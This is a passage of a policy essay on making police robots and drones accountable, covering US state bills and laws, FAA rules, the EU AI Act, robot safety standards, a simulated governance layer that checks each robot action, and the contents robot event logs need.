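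Civil liberties groups and companies that sell robots to the police don't usually support the same bill, but a ban on weapons would change little for Boston Dynamics. It had already pledged, with five other companies, not to weaponise its robots, and its policy chief Brendan Schulman said that makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots "threaten public trust". The bill would apply the same rule to its competitors and customers. The company's support doesn't show that manufacturers would accept command logs or a duty to disable misused robots, since H.5444 requires neither. The original bill also had public records and warrant requirements for police robots in general, so support for it doesn't necessarily mean support for the narrower text.

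The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The Senate sent it to its Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed no further action at the end of August. The bill will probably fail this session. New rules let a bill advance after 31 July only if both chambers have passed it and begun negotiating, according to GBH's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026). The chambers also hold informal sessions, but any single lawmaker can block a bill in those, as Streetsblog Massachusetts' *State House Democrats Flub Major Legislation As Formal Sessions End* (2024) notes.

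As an alternative, Mintz had suggested putting the robot provisions into the state's economic development bill, which was still pending at the end of July. If lawmakers don't add them, the sponsors will have to file again next year. According to Young, legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017.

### Cost, unread reports and rubber stamps

A small police department may have no staff to spare for records and audits. Isaacs and colleagues present Chula Vista as a model, since it publishes flight maps and response times and trains its pilots continually, but they admit that many agencies lack the resources or the will to copy it.

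The paperwork shouldn't take much time. If an officer spent five minutes on a form for every flight, Las Vegas's 8,874 missions in 2025 would have taken about 740 hours, or a little over a third of a full-time job. A department with one flight a day would need about 30 hours a year. Drone software already stores the video and flight path, which should make the form quicker to complete. For robots used in executing search warrants, the Policing Project's *Search* proposes that police record their reasons beforehand in a form that nobody can alter, and suggests that an officer could state them to a body camera. Audits and safety tests cost more, but state officials, standards bodies and vendors would pay for most of them. Departments would have to pay for training, but a department that can't afford to train its pilots probably shouldn't be flying drones over people.

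Most residents won't read the reports, but a few persistent readers may be enough, as EFF's count of drone programmes from federal records showed. Disclosure laws can also make police state their rules more clearly. The NYPD used to cover tactical robots such as Digidog under a policy on "situational awareness cameras". After the city amended its surveillance disclosure law in 2025, the department wrote a separate policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026). Low readership is a stronger objection to H.5444, because a yearly list of bomb-squad jobs that omits the results would give even a persistent reader little to work with.

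The objection that human approval will become a formality is harder to answer. A pilot can approve a recommended launch with one click, and may stop checking the recommendations after a few hundred sensible ones. A statute that requires approval can't make the pilot think about it first. For weapons, Isaacs and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, which locks the operator out until a supervisor has approved the force and certified that it follows the rules. That would be too slow for launching a drone to a cardiac arrest. A legislature could instead require agencies to publish how often pilots reject the software's recommendations. If a department's pilots had accepted all 5,000 recommendations they received, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether they were using any judgment.

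When a named pilot must give approval, an injured person knows whom to question, even if the approval was careless. But the pilot could be blamed for something the software did, such as flying too low or following the wrong car. To prevent this, the record has to separate the pilot's commands from the robot's autonomous actions. H.5444 doesn't require that, even for armed robots.

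## The case for relying on existing police and aviation law

Many police bodies and robot makers think existing law already provides most of the accountability these robots need. They see a robot as a tool, like a patrol car or a helicopter, and the officer who uses it must already obey the rules on searches, force and flying. If a department needs more specific rules, its chief can write a policy within weeks. Massachusetts legislators, by contrast, introduced their robot bill in 2023 and have not yet enacted it.

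Adam Bry's objection to manufacturers writing bans for their customers fits this view, although he was answering a question about the military. If the law already governs the customer, the supplier has no obvious need to add its own rules.

The argument depends on a person really being in charge of the robot, and police drone groups say that one is. DRONERESPONDERS (2025), a group that speaks for public safety drone programmes, complained that a draft federal rule on long-distance flights assumes total autonomy, which it said these programmes don't have. That is true of most launches, but less so when a drone chooses its own path while following a fleeing car.

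### What the Constitution already covers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, whatever equipment the police use. Officers generally need a warrant to search a home, so they would need one to fly a drone into it except in an emergency. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal camera at it from the street. That ruling bears directly on the use of police drones, many of which carry thermal cameras.

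The Constitution offers less protection outdoors. In the 1980s the Supreme Court allowed police to look without a warrant into fenced yards from a plane at 1,000 feet and a helicopter at 400 feet. Drones fly at similar heights or lower, and police can use their zoom lenses to see well into a home through a window. Isaacs and colleagues think these rulings may not be enough, and suggest that legislators require a warrant for such surveillance.

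Existing law is harder to apply when police use a drone to follow someone. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) interprets *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) as requiring a warrant for sustained tracking. In that case the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, and the Court held that getting even seven days of them was a search. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in 2021 to planes that photographed much of Baltimore. Under these rulings, police would probably need a warrant to store months of drone footage and search it for one person's car. Following a car with a drone for ten minutes looks much more like an ordinary police tail, which needs no warrant.

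### Ohio's new law and California's AB 481

State laws fill some of these gaps. Isaacs and colleagues counted 20 states with laws on police drones in 2023. Nearly all had some kind of warrant requirement, but only seven dealt with weapons and two with facial recognition.

Ohio joined them on 6 October 2026, when House Bill 251 took effect. Under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.61* (2026), police who would need a warrant to search a place in person also need one to send a drone inside or observe the interior with it. Prosecutors can't use evidence obtained without that warrant in a criminal case. This applies the existing rule for officers to a machine, which should appeal to people who regard robots as tools. But the state chapter of the Law Enforcement Drone Association opposed the bill, according to the witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 251* record.

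Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.62* (2026) lists nine kinds of surveillance that need no warrant. Some are easy to defend, such as surveillance of emergencies, crash scenes and flood damage, but others are broad. Police may gather information in a public area if they reasonably suspect criminal activity there, even if they suspect no particular person. They may also fly over a place to observe what is "otherwise visible to the naked eye". The courts will have to decide whether that means visible from the air or from the ground, because a tenth-floor living room can be seen from a helicopter but not from the pavement.

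Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.63* (2026) bars police drones armed with "any lethal weapon". The ban doesn't cover pepper gel or ground robots, and it probably doesn't cover tear gas.

Ohio has stronger record-keeping rules than the Massachusetts bill. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.64* (2026) requires police to document the flight data for every surveillance flight and verify that it is complete. The data is a public record unless an exemption applies. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.60* (2026) defines flight data as the planned and actual flight, including its duration, path and objectives. The data could therefore show that a drone left its planned route, but not necessarily whether the pilot or the software turned it.

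The law lets people accused of a crime obtain what a drone recorded about them, but exempts the drone's "operational capabilities." If a defendant argued that the tracking software had switched from one man in a grey hoodie to another, prosecutors could cite this exemption to avoid explaining how the software works.

California's AB 481 classes remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles as military equipment. Before police acquire or use such equipment, their city council or other governing body must approve a written policy in public, and police must then report on its use every year. The law leaves the content of the policy to the governing body. San Francisco's supervisors followed this process when they approved lethal robots with explosives in 2022, and again when they reversed that decision.

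### What aviation law requires

The FAA normally requires pilots to keep their drones in sight. A DFR programme that flies drones out of the pilot's sight therefore needs permission, usually a waiver from Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones. The FAA has simplified the application for public safety agencies, and Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* describes a flowchart, checklists and guidelines for explaining why a flight will be safe.

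Safety here means not hitting aircraft or people. An agency with a waiver has satisfied the FAA that its drone can cross the city without a collision, but residents can't tell from the waiver whether police had a good reason to send the drone.

The FAA wants to replace case-by-case waivers with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rule was not final on 3 December 2026, and it imposes no requirements until the FAA issues it. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, almost a year late, and the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The legal deadline is 7 December.

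The proposal would improve the records. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, named for flight "beyond visual line of sight", lists what operators would have to keep for each flight:

- the date, time and duration
- the aircraft's registration number
- the purpose of the flight
- the path, including origin, destination and altitudes
- the names of the staff assigned to it
- the landing locations

Operators would also have to tell the FAA about lost links, loss of control, unplanned landings and any flight that caused more than $500 in property damage. Still, knowing who was assigned to a flight doesn't establish which movements that person commanded.

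The FAA's proposed requirements for human roles are looser than current police practice. Operators whose fleet or aircraft size requires a full certificate would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need only a permit, and the FAA lists public safety among the uses that could qualify.

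Police groups dislike the FAA's proposed Part 108. In Day's *What FAA Part 108 Could Mean for Public Safety Drone Operations*, a public safety drone advocate argues that the FAA designed the rule for delivery companies with preplanned, automated flights. Day thinks it would override waivers that departments have already earned and impose costs that small agencies can't afford. Commercial UAV News reports that police in Irving, Texas, told the FAA the rule could ground their drone as first responder (DFR) programme. These departments want to rely on existing aviation law partly because the new rule might be worse for them.

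Government agencies can also fly some missions as "public aircraft", under an FAA certificate issued to the agency. It is unclear from the fact sheet whether police could keep using that route for long-distance flights. If they could, the proposal's new requirements for records and roles might not apply to them, and neither might its ban on flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and sporting events.

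### Does federal law already ban armed drones?

Isaacs and colleagues write that federal rules already prohibit weapons on drones, citing section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, but EFF argues that police drones remain unarmed mainly because of manufacturers' policies. Both claims are correct, but they apply to different weapons.

Section 363 forbids a person to operate an unmanned aircraft "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorises it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $25,000. The section contains no exception for police, so the better reading is that they too need the FAA's permission. A city might argue that it isn't a "person", but federal aviation law elsewhere defines the word to include government bodies, and the officer at the controls is plainly a person.

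The definition of a dangerous weapon matters more. Congress borrowed it from a criminal statute, under which the weapon must be used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. A gun or a bomb qualifies. Pepper gel usually causes neither, so a police drone that sprayed it would probably be legal under this section, and a stun device could be argued either way. A drone that rams somebody at 50 miles per hour could cause serious injury, but "equipped" with a weapon is an odd description of a drone that is itself the weapon. The school drones in Florida and Georgia are also a difficult case because they would mostly fly indoors, where the FAA doesn't normally regulate flights.

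Section 363 doesn't apply to ground robots because they are not aircraft, so Dallas police could repeat what they did in 2016 without asking the FAA. Federal law bars police from putting a gun on a drone without special permission, but it doesn't bar armed ground robots or, probably, most less-lethal drones.

### Rules that departments write for themselves

Departments can write rules quickly. The Los Angeles Police Department created its permanent drone unit by an internal order dated the day its pilot programme ended. The department says the unit doesn't patrol with drones and sends them only to calls or when officers ask. Operators may not intentionally record homes, yards or other private places without a warrant or an emergency.

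The Los Angeles rules are vaguer about everyone else. The LAPD tells residents that officers "are not interested in recording" people who aren't committing a crime or under investigation for one, but this doesn't limit what officers may do. The camera starts recording only when the drone reaches the scene, which protects the privacy of people along the route but means there is no video if the drone hits something on the way. Isaacs and colleagues would record the whole flight and delete the video after a set period unless an investigation needs it.

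New York's policy is more detailed. The NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) lets drones circle a scene, fly preset routes and use object recognition to follow a person or vehicle during a pursuit, all under a pilot's supervision. It bars the use of drones for traffic enforcement, routine foot patrol or immobilising a vehicle or suspect. The department deleted a statement that its drones don't use artificial intelligence after members of the public pointed out that the term has no standard definition. The deletion was probably wise, because the drones can recognise and follow people.

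Under the same policy, the department can easily make exceptions for itself. The Chief of Department, or someone the chief picks, may approve drones for "other situations" and decides how to handle uses the policy doesn't address. A city law requires the NYPD to publish an addendum describing any additional uses, so New Yorkers should at least find out about them. The department revised the policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to that law, so some of the policy's detail is there because of a statute.

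A draft policy in New Orleans let a single official, the police superintendent, approve weapons on drones. Under section 363, the superintendent would also need the FAA's approval for a gun. But federal law might not require any approval beyond the superintendent's for pepper spray. In California, a police chief who wanted to put pepper spray on a drone would first have to win a public vote.

Police in Berkeley, California, proposed strict rules for a DFR programme and still met resistance. The city's Police Accountability Board asked a law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to review the proposal. Maftah, who presented the review, found the draft stricter than other cities' policies in several ways. It allowed 13 emergency uses, required police to publish each deployment within 14 days and deleted footage that wasn't evidence within 60 days. The watch commander, the police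 chief and the city manager all had to approve each use. If police sought all three approvals for every call, the drone would rarely arrive before the officers.

Maftah nevertheless recommended that the city reject the proposal, because "policy language alone has proven insufficient". The review's main example is San Francisco, where 78 percent of drone missions were for property crimes and police also flew drones at the Pride celebrations. But Maftah doesn't identify a rule that those flights broke, so the flights may show only that San Francisco's rules were broad.

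Oakland is a better example. California law prohibits Oakland police from sharing certain data with federal agencies, yet according to Maftah the department allowed access marked as federal through Flock Safety's platform in 2025. The rule was clear, but the software's settings didn't match it. Maftah therefore wants Berkeley to write its limits into the purchase contract and keep the data on systems the city controls. Those steps would help control access to the data, but a contract can do little to stop a pilot from sending a drone to the wrong sort of call.

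The review's statistical argument against drones is weak. Maftah compares how San Francisco's clearance rates (the share of crimes police solve) changed before and after drones arrived. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police used drones heavily, the yearly improvement grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For rape, arson and larceny, where they used few or none, it grew by 5.9 points. That gap depends on a large swing in arson. Without arson, the comparison group's average is minus 0.9 points, and the drone group looks slightly better. Maftah calls the comparison descriptive rather than causal, and it is weak evidence either for or against drones.

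### Do rules for officers work for robots?

A legislature that accepted the tool argument could pass a one-line law applying every rule for police officers to police robots. Isaacs and colleagues take this idea seriously because it would be quick and would fill many gaps, but they also explain why it would go wrong.

Some police rules restrain officers, such as the need for a warrant or the ban on coercive questioning. These generally apply to robots too, because an arbitrary search is no less harmful when a robot does it. Other rules give officers powers, often because the job is dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues argue that these powers don't automatically extend to robots. Legislators should decide first whether robots should do the task at all, and then whether a machine with nobody inside it needs the same latitude as a frightened officer.

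The protective frisk is their clearest example. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who reasonably suspects someone of a crime may stop that person briefly. If the officer also reasonably suspects that the person is armed and dangerous, the officer may pat down their outer clothing for weapons. The Court allowed the frisk because the officer is within reach of a possible gun.

No American police robot makes stops by itself today, but suppose one stopped a man at a street corner while its operator watched from headquarters. A bulge in his jacket might be a gun, but there would be no officer for him to shoot, so the main reason for a frisk would be gone. Passers-by might still be at risk, and *Terry* mentions danger to others, but the robot could warn them away and wait. Once an officer walked up to the man, the officer would be at risk and could frisk him.

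The power to frisk should therefore depend on whether a person is within reach of the danger, not on whether a machine does the searching. The same test should apply to protective sweeps, the quick searches police may make of a home during an arrest in case somebody is hiding there. If officers are in the hallway handcuffing a suspect, a man with a gun in the bedroom threatens them even if a robot opens the door. If the officers are all outside, he doesn't, and police should need another reason to look. This test improves on the view of Isaacs and colleagues, who think officer safety justifies these sweeps much less when a robot does the looking.

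The restraining rules also have a weakness. Police may watch people in public without a warrant, and for most of history this did little harm because departments had few officers to spare for it. A city with dozens of drones could watch far more people under the same rule. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that equal rules would be an improvement but not enough.

### The force standard when nobody is in danger

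Courts judge police force under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the Supreme Court ruled that force must be objectively reasonable. The case began when police in Charlotte, North Carolina, injured a diabetic man who had hurried out of a shop while looking for orange juice for an insulin reaction. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions.

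Under this test, a robot's operator has little reason to use force against a man with a knife who threatens only the robot, but may have good reason if he threatens a hostage. The existing standard produces this sensible result without mentioning robots, which supports relying on it.

The constitutional standard for police force works less well where it takes the viewpoint of an officer "on the scene", because a robot's operator isn't there. The operator may see less than an officer would, because the camera is narrow and the video is delayed, but has more time, can ask a supervisor and can reverse the robot at no risk to anyone. A judge who gave that operator the full allowance for split-second decisions would be excusing unnecessary haste. Isaacs and colleagues point out that many departments copy the constitutional standard into their force policies, which are written for an officer who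 is present and possibly afraid. They want stricter rules for robots, with strong duties to de-escalate and an independent, public review each time police use a robot to apply force.

Under *Graham*, police may also count resistance or flight in favour of using force, even when the person endangers nobody. This matters in the Lubbock case, where officers drove a robot onto a man who ran from tear gas. The test for deadly force is stricter, and under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think he poses a serious danger. The ordinary test applies to pinning someone under a robot. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court told judges to consider the events leading up to the force as well as the final moment, so a judge could now ask whether police needed to send the robot in at all.

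The larger problem arises when nobody decided to use force. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police seize a person only when they stop his movement "through means intentionally applied". An officer who drives a robot onto a suspect meets that test. If a patrol robot planned its own route and trapped a man against a wall without anyone at the police department intending it, there may have been no seizure, in which case *Graham* would not apply. The man could still sue for negligence, but he would have to find out what the software was doing and who should have prevented it.

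## The case for building accountability into the machine

A man trapped by a patrol robot could ask a court to make the police disclose what the robot's software was doing, but the police would have nothing to disclose if the robot never stored what its sensors detected. Similarly, a rule that operators must be able to stop a robot doesn't help if the robot can't receive the command. Product regulators and many engineers therefore want records, limits and a working stop command to be conditions for selling or using a robot.

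A police chief can order pilots to keep better notes but can't make a drone save data it was designed to discard. The manufacturer can change that design for every department that buys the drone.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, argue that most frameworks for trustworthy AI were developed for digital systems and neglect machines whose actions are physically irreversible. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The car's perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then pulled over instead of staying still. A log of the car's movements would show an ordinary pull-over, so an investigator would also need the perception software's output to find the cause. Yang and colleagues add that physical machines need auditable hardware, which digital AI frameworks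 don't require. A dirty sensor or a worn brake could matter as much as the code in a police robot.

### Which robots the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious law of this kind. Before providers sell "high-risk" AI systems, it requires them to build in automatic logging and human oversight and to document how the systems work. A robot's software can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product laws in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment.

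The list of high-risk AI systems that the European Union (2024) adopted includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or decides who gets help first (Annex III, point 5(d)). A product like Aerodome, which can send a drone to a 911 call by itself, would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe. Adding a pilot who clicks to approve wouldn't change that. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a provider can't avoid it simply by requiring a human to take part.

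Gunshot detectors are harder to classify. The European Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, place gunshot detection outside the law enforcement part of the list because it analyses sounds, not people. But the Commission also treats linked systems with a joint purpose as one system. If a European city connected its detectors to drones that launched automatically, as Montevideo may have done, the combined system would probably count as automated dispatch. This assumes that a police drone is an emergency response service. The Commission's examples don't settle that, but a drone that flies to a shooting seems to fit the description.

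Rescue robots are mostly exempt under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services* describes a display that combines data from rescue robots, drones and human responders to show a commander the location and body temperature of casualties. The Commission would exempt it because it presents facts without ranking anyone. If the software started to suggest whom to rescue first, that reason would no longer apply.

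Annex III doesn't list patrol, pursuit or the use of force by robots. Its law enforcement part, point 6, covers lie detectors and systems that assess who might offend or become a victim of crime, judge the reliability of evidence, or profile people in criminal investigations. The list is exhaustive, so a court can't add a robot to it by analogy. The AI Act Service Desk concludes that surveying a crime scene for armed people and weapons doesn't by itself make a robot or drone high-risk. Software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance also falls outside point 6.

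Using biometrics can put a robot on the Act's high-risk list, under point 1 of Annex III. A drone that followed a man by the colour of his jacket would probably stay off the list, but one that identified him by his face could fall under point 1, unless the Act banned that use outright. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that the Act classes autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk under point 1, but that point covers only biometrics.

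### The exceptions for aircraft and machinery

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, the Act leaves similar requirements to each industry's rules. Civil aviation law, which covers drones, is in Section B. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI safety components.

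Those aviation rules may not apply to police flights, because the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, doesn't cover aircraft while they carry out police, firefighting, search and rescue or similar public work for a member state, unless the state chooses to apply it. A manufacturer that sells the same drone to surveyors and to the police will probably build it to the ordinary rules anyway, but one that makes a drone only for police has no such commercial reason to. The aviation exception affects only systems that are high-risk through Annex I. Software that dispatches drones is high-risk through Annex III, so all the high-risk duties still apply to it.

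Ground robots used to be in a stronger position because machinery law was in Section A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, moved it to Section B in July. The Commission must now add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and incident reports, to the machinery regulation. An explainer, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That is fair for a warehouse robot, but the machinery regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes. Boston Dynamics's Spot, which factories also buy, should be covered if its AI performs a safety function and needs an outside assessment, but a robot designed solely for police would not be.

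The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a drone or ground robot merely because it flies itself to a scene, follows a suspect, patrols a station, sprays pepper gel or pins someone to the floor. European law will therefore impose more requirements on the software that sorts emergency calls than on a purpose-built police robot that uses force. The European Commission must assess every year whether Annex III needs amending, and it could propose adding robotic force, since law enforcement is already one of the list's eight areas.

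Even for covered systems, the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The machinery requirements should also apply by the later date.

A provider that has sold even one copy of a system before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore buy an old model of dispatch software in 2029 that wouldn't have to meet the rules until the following August.

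The Commission's guidelines and examples are drafts, so they could also change. As the GeoAI and the Law Newsletter points out, they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

### IEEE 7001: transparency for whom?

Laws like the AI Act state duties such as transparency in general terms and rely on technical standards for the detail. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make transparency something a buyer can test.

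Different people need to know different things about the same robot, so the standard distinguishes users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. Each level describes a property, and an assessor checks whether the robot has it.

For users, level 1 requires written information about how the system behaves, with examples, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask for a brief explanation of what the robot has just done, so a pilot could ask why a drone stopped following a car. At level 4, the user can also ask what the robot would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains its behavior continuously and adapts to the user's needs. For accident investigators, the higher levels concern recorded data, including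 the reasons for the robot's decisions.

A city could use these levels to specify a robot before it is built or to compare two already on sale. But IEEE 7001 doesn't set the level that a police robot should reach. An accurate assessment could give a drone a 4 for its pilot and a 0 for the people underneath it. A legislature that relied on the standard would have to set a minimum for each group, including bystanders, whom manufacturers have the least commercial reason to please. Whether such explanations help anyone challenge a robot's action is a separate question.

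### Robot safety standards leave out the police

Two safety standards look relevant to ground robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and includes requirements for protective stops and limits on hazardous movement. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk, so it deals with contact between robots and the public. Qin and colleagues suggest drawing on both standards for limits that software could enforce.

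Neither standard was written for police robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes law enforcement uses, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes "public force" robots and flying robots. An engineer could still use their methods for a patrol robot, and probably should. But the standards treat contact mainly as a hazard to control. They don't address a robot that blocks a doorway on purpose, or how to decide whether its operator had grounds to block it.

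Emergency robots also have their own test methods, which the US standards agency NIST developed with the standards body ASTM International. These measure how well a robot climbs stairs, crosses rubble, handles objects or keeps its radio link. They help a bomb squad choose a machine that can reach the bomb, but they don't test whether the robot keeps a reliable record of who ordered the detonation.

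### A layer of software that checks each action

The design by Qin and colleagues is meant to enforce limits while the robot is working. It puts a separate layer of software between the program that plans the robot's actions and the motors that carry them out. The planner can propose any action, but it can move the robot only through this layer. A department could then change the robot's limits without rewriting its planner.

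Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where people are working. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The planner proposes an action from a list of registered abilities, such as grasping. Each ability comes with a description of the permissions it needs, how risky it is and whether the robot can reverse it.
2. The layer checks whether the rules permit that ability in this setting, and then checks the particular request. It can allow the request, refuse it, change it or refer it to a person. Because people are nearby, it reduces the force and speed of the grasp.
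3. The robot starts the action within those limits.
4. A monitoring program, the watcher, compares the robot's force, speed, position and progress with the rules. It notices that someone has walked into the robot's zone.
5. The recovery program pauses the robot. In other cases it might try again, stop altogether or return the robot to a safe position.
6. A person decides what happens next, and can approve the action, stop it or take control.
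7. The layer records the proposal, the checks, any alerts, the human commands and the outcome.

For a police robot, the last step may be the most valuable. If the planner specified full speed and the layer halved it, the record would include both speeds. An investigator could then tell whether an injury came from a bad plan, a bad limit or a person's command.

### What the simulations found

Qin and colleagues tested the design in a simulator, using a robot arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. In half the trials, the robot attempted something it had no authority to do. In the rest, something went wrong during an action, such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close.

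They compared their layer with five alternatives. Two of these imitated published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which screen a robot's plans before it acts.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during action | Violations where the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
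| Checks inside each ability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style screening | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style screening | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Separate governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The new design was no better than the two screening systems at blocking unauthorised actions, but it did better once the robot started moving. When Qin and colleagues removed the watcher, detection fell to zero, and when they removed the recovery program, successful recoveries fell from 93.0 to 31.1 percent. This is decent evidence that the parts do different jobs and that screening plans beforehand isn't enough.

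The detection rate means much less. The watcher detected each violation with a probability that Qin and colleagues had chosen in advance, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the setting, and didn't have to interpret camera images or sensor readings. The average was 0.60, so the measured rate of 61.3 percent largely reproduces the assumption. When they raised the probability to 1, detection rose to 96.4 percent and no unsafe action continued. They warn that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms, but they don't report how many occurred in that test. Staff would soon switch off a watcher that kept stopping a patrol robot unnecessarily.

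The watcher caught only 24.8 percent of the cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people in just one of the four simulated settings, the one for spaces shared with humans. Qin and colleagues call this a calibration problem, but in a police robot it would be a serious design error. A robot configured for an empty station at night might not detect a man asleep on the platform. Police robots should check for people in every setting, even if this causes some needless stops.

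In another test, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval. The simulator generated the approvals at random, so the test shows that the approval check works but not whether a tired supervisor would use it sensibly. The layer also never refused a legitimate action, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation.

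The checks are unlikely to slow a robot noticeably. They took less than a microsecond before each action, and Qin and colleagues estimate that passing messages on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds, while a robot's ordinary control commands are milliseconds apart. A bigger difficulty is that some newer robots turn camera images directly into movement, without choosing from a list of abilities. For these robots, the layer would have to limit where or how fast they move instead. For example, it could keep a drone that is chasing a runner above a certain height without approving each turn.

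The simulations justify building a prototype and testing it on a real robot among real people, but they aren't enough to tell a police department that the layer will catch 61 percent, or any other percentage, of dangerous movements.

### Objections from lawyers and police critics

Standards are usually voluntary, and many cost money to read. A resident who wants to know what ISO 13482 requires of a robot has to buy the standard. This is a poor basis for public accountability, but it is the easiest problem to fix. A legislature can make a standard compulsory, and a city can write one into its purchase contract. IEEE offers its standard 7001 for free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to certain standards that support EU product law.

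A more serious objection is that certification tests the product and not its use. Police can still use a drone with perfect logs and a reliable stop button to film a lawful protest. This objection is valid but limited. No test laboratory can certify a mission it has never seen, which is a good reason to keep the statutes and police rules that the other camps defend.

Those rules have the opposite weakness, though, as in Oakland, where the software's settings didn't match the law. A machine can help close that sort of gap if it is built to launch only after a named operator enters a permitted purpose, and to fly only within an approved area. An operator could still lie about the purpose, but an auditor would have the operator's name and could check the stated purpose against the video.

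Finally, some legal terms are hard to express as code. Qin and colleagues' layer uses rules of the form "if this condition holds, then allow, change, refuse or refer". Speed, height and distance fit that form well. Whether force is "proportionate" depends on what the person did, what else the police could have tried and how much harm they were trying to prevent, and lawyers disagree about it even when they have months to study the video. An engineer who reduced it to a score would be making a legal judgement that people couldn't see from the score.

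The best reply is that engineers should code only the clear limits and leave every other decision to a person. The ACLU of Florida's rule against pushing, nudging or pressing people would work well as a limit, because a sensor can detect contact and the robot wouldn't have to assess proportionality. A rescue robot would need different limits, since it may have to drag someone out of a fire.

This reply holds only if someone is available to make the decision. If a supervisor is watching six robots and two need a decision at the same time, the designers must already have settled what the second robot does while it waits.

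## Whether records can show what a robot did and who decided it

If one of those two robots backs into someone while the supervisor is dealing with the other, an investigator will want to know what the robot had detected behind it, which rule made it reverse and who approved that rule.

Most police drones already keep a flight log of their position, height, speed and battery level from moment to moment. To find out why a drone went where it did, an investigator needs a decision record, which stores what the software detected, what options it had and what people told it to do. The flight data Ohio now requires police to keep is mostly a flight log, with the mission's objectives added.

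### What an event record has to hold

An event record, meaning the time-stamped log of a robot's inputs, commands, decisions and movements, should answer both questions. It needs at least the following:

- the alert, order or rule that set off the action
- the sensor data the software used, such as camera frames and GPS positions
- what the software detected, and how confident it was
- the actions it considered, and the one it took
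- each human command, and who gave it
- each override, with the times when the robot received it and carried it out
- the control mode, meaning whether a person or the software was steering
- the versions of the software, map and settings in use
- the outcome, including any injury, damage or arrest

Some of these seemingly clerical items could decide a case. A drone that hits a crane may have been using a map from before the crane went up. Two departments can run the same software with different limits on how close a drone may fly to people, so the version number alone doesn't show which limit applied. If three shifts share one login, the log shows which desk was used but not who was using it.

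The gunshot detector, the drone and the operator's screen may also run on separate clocks. If the drone's clock is three seconds ahead of the operator's, an operator who stopped the drone late could appear to have stopped it promptly.

The list of actions the software considered is the hardest item to record, because robots that turn camera images directly into movement never produce one. For these robots, the best substitute is to store the inputs and the exact software version, so that engineers can rerun the decision and test how changes affect the result.

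### An invented incident in a car park

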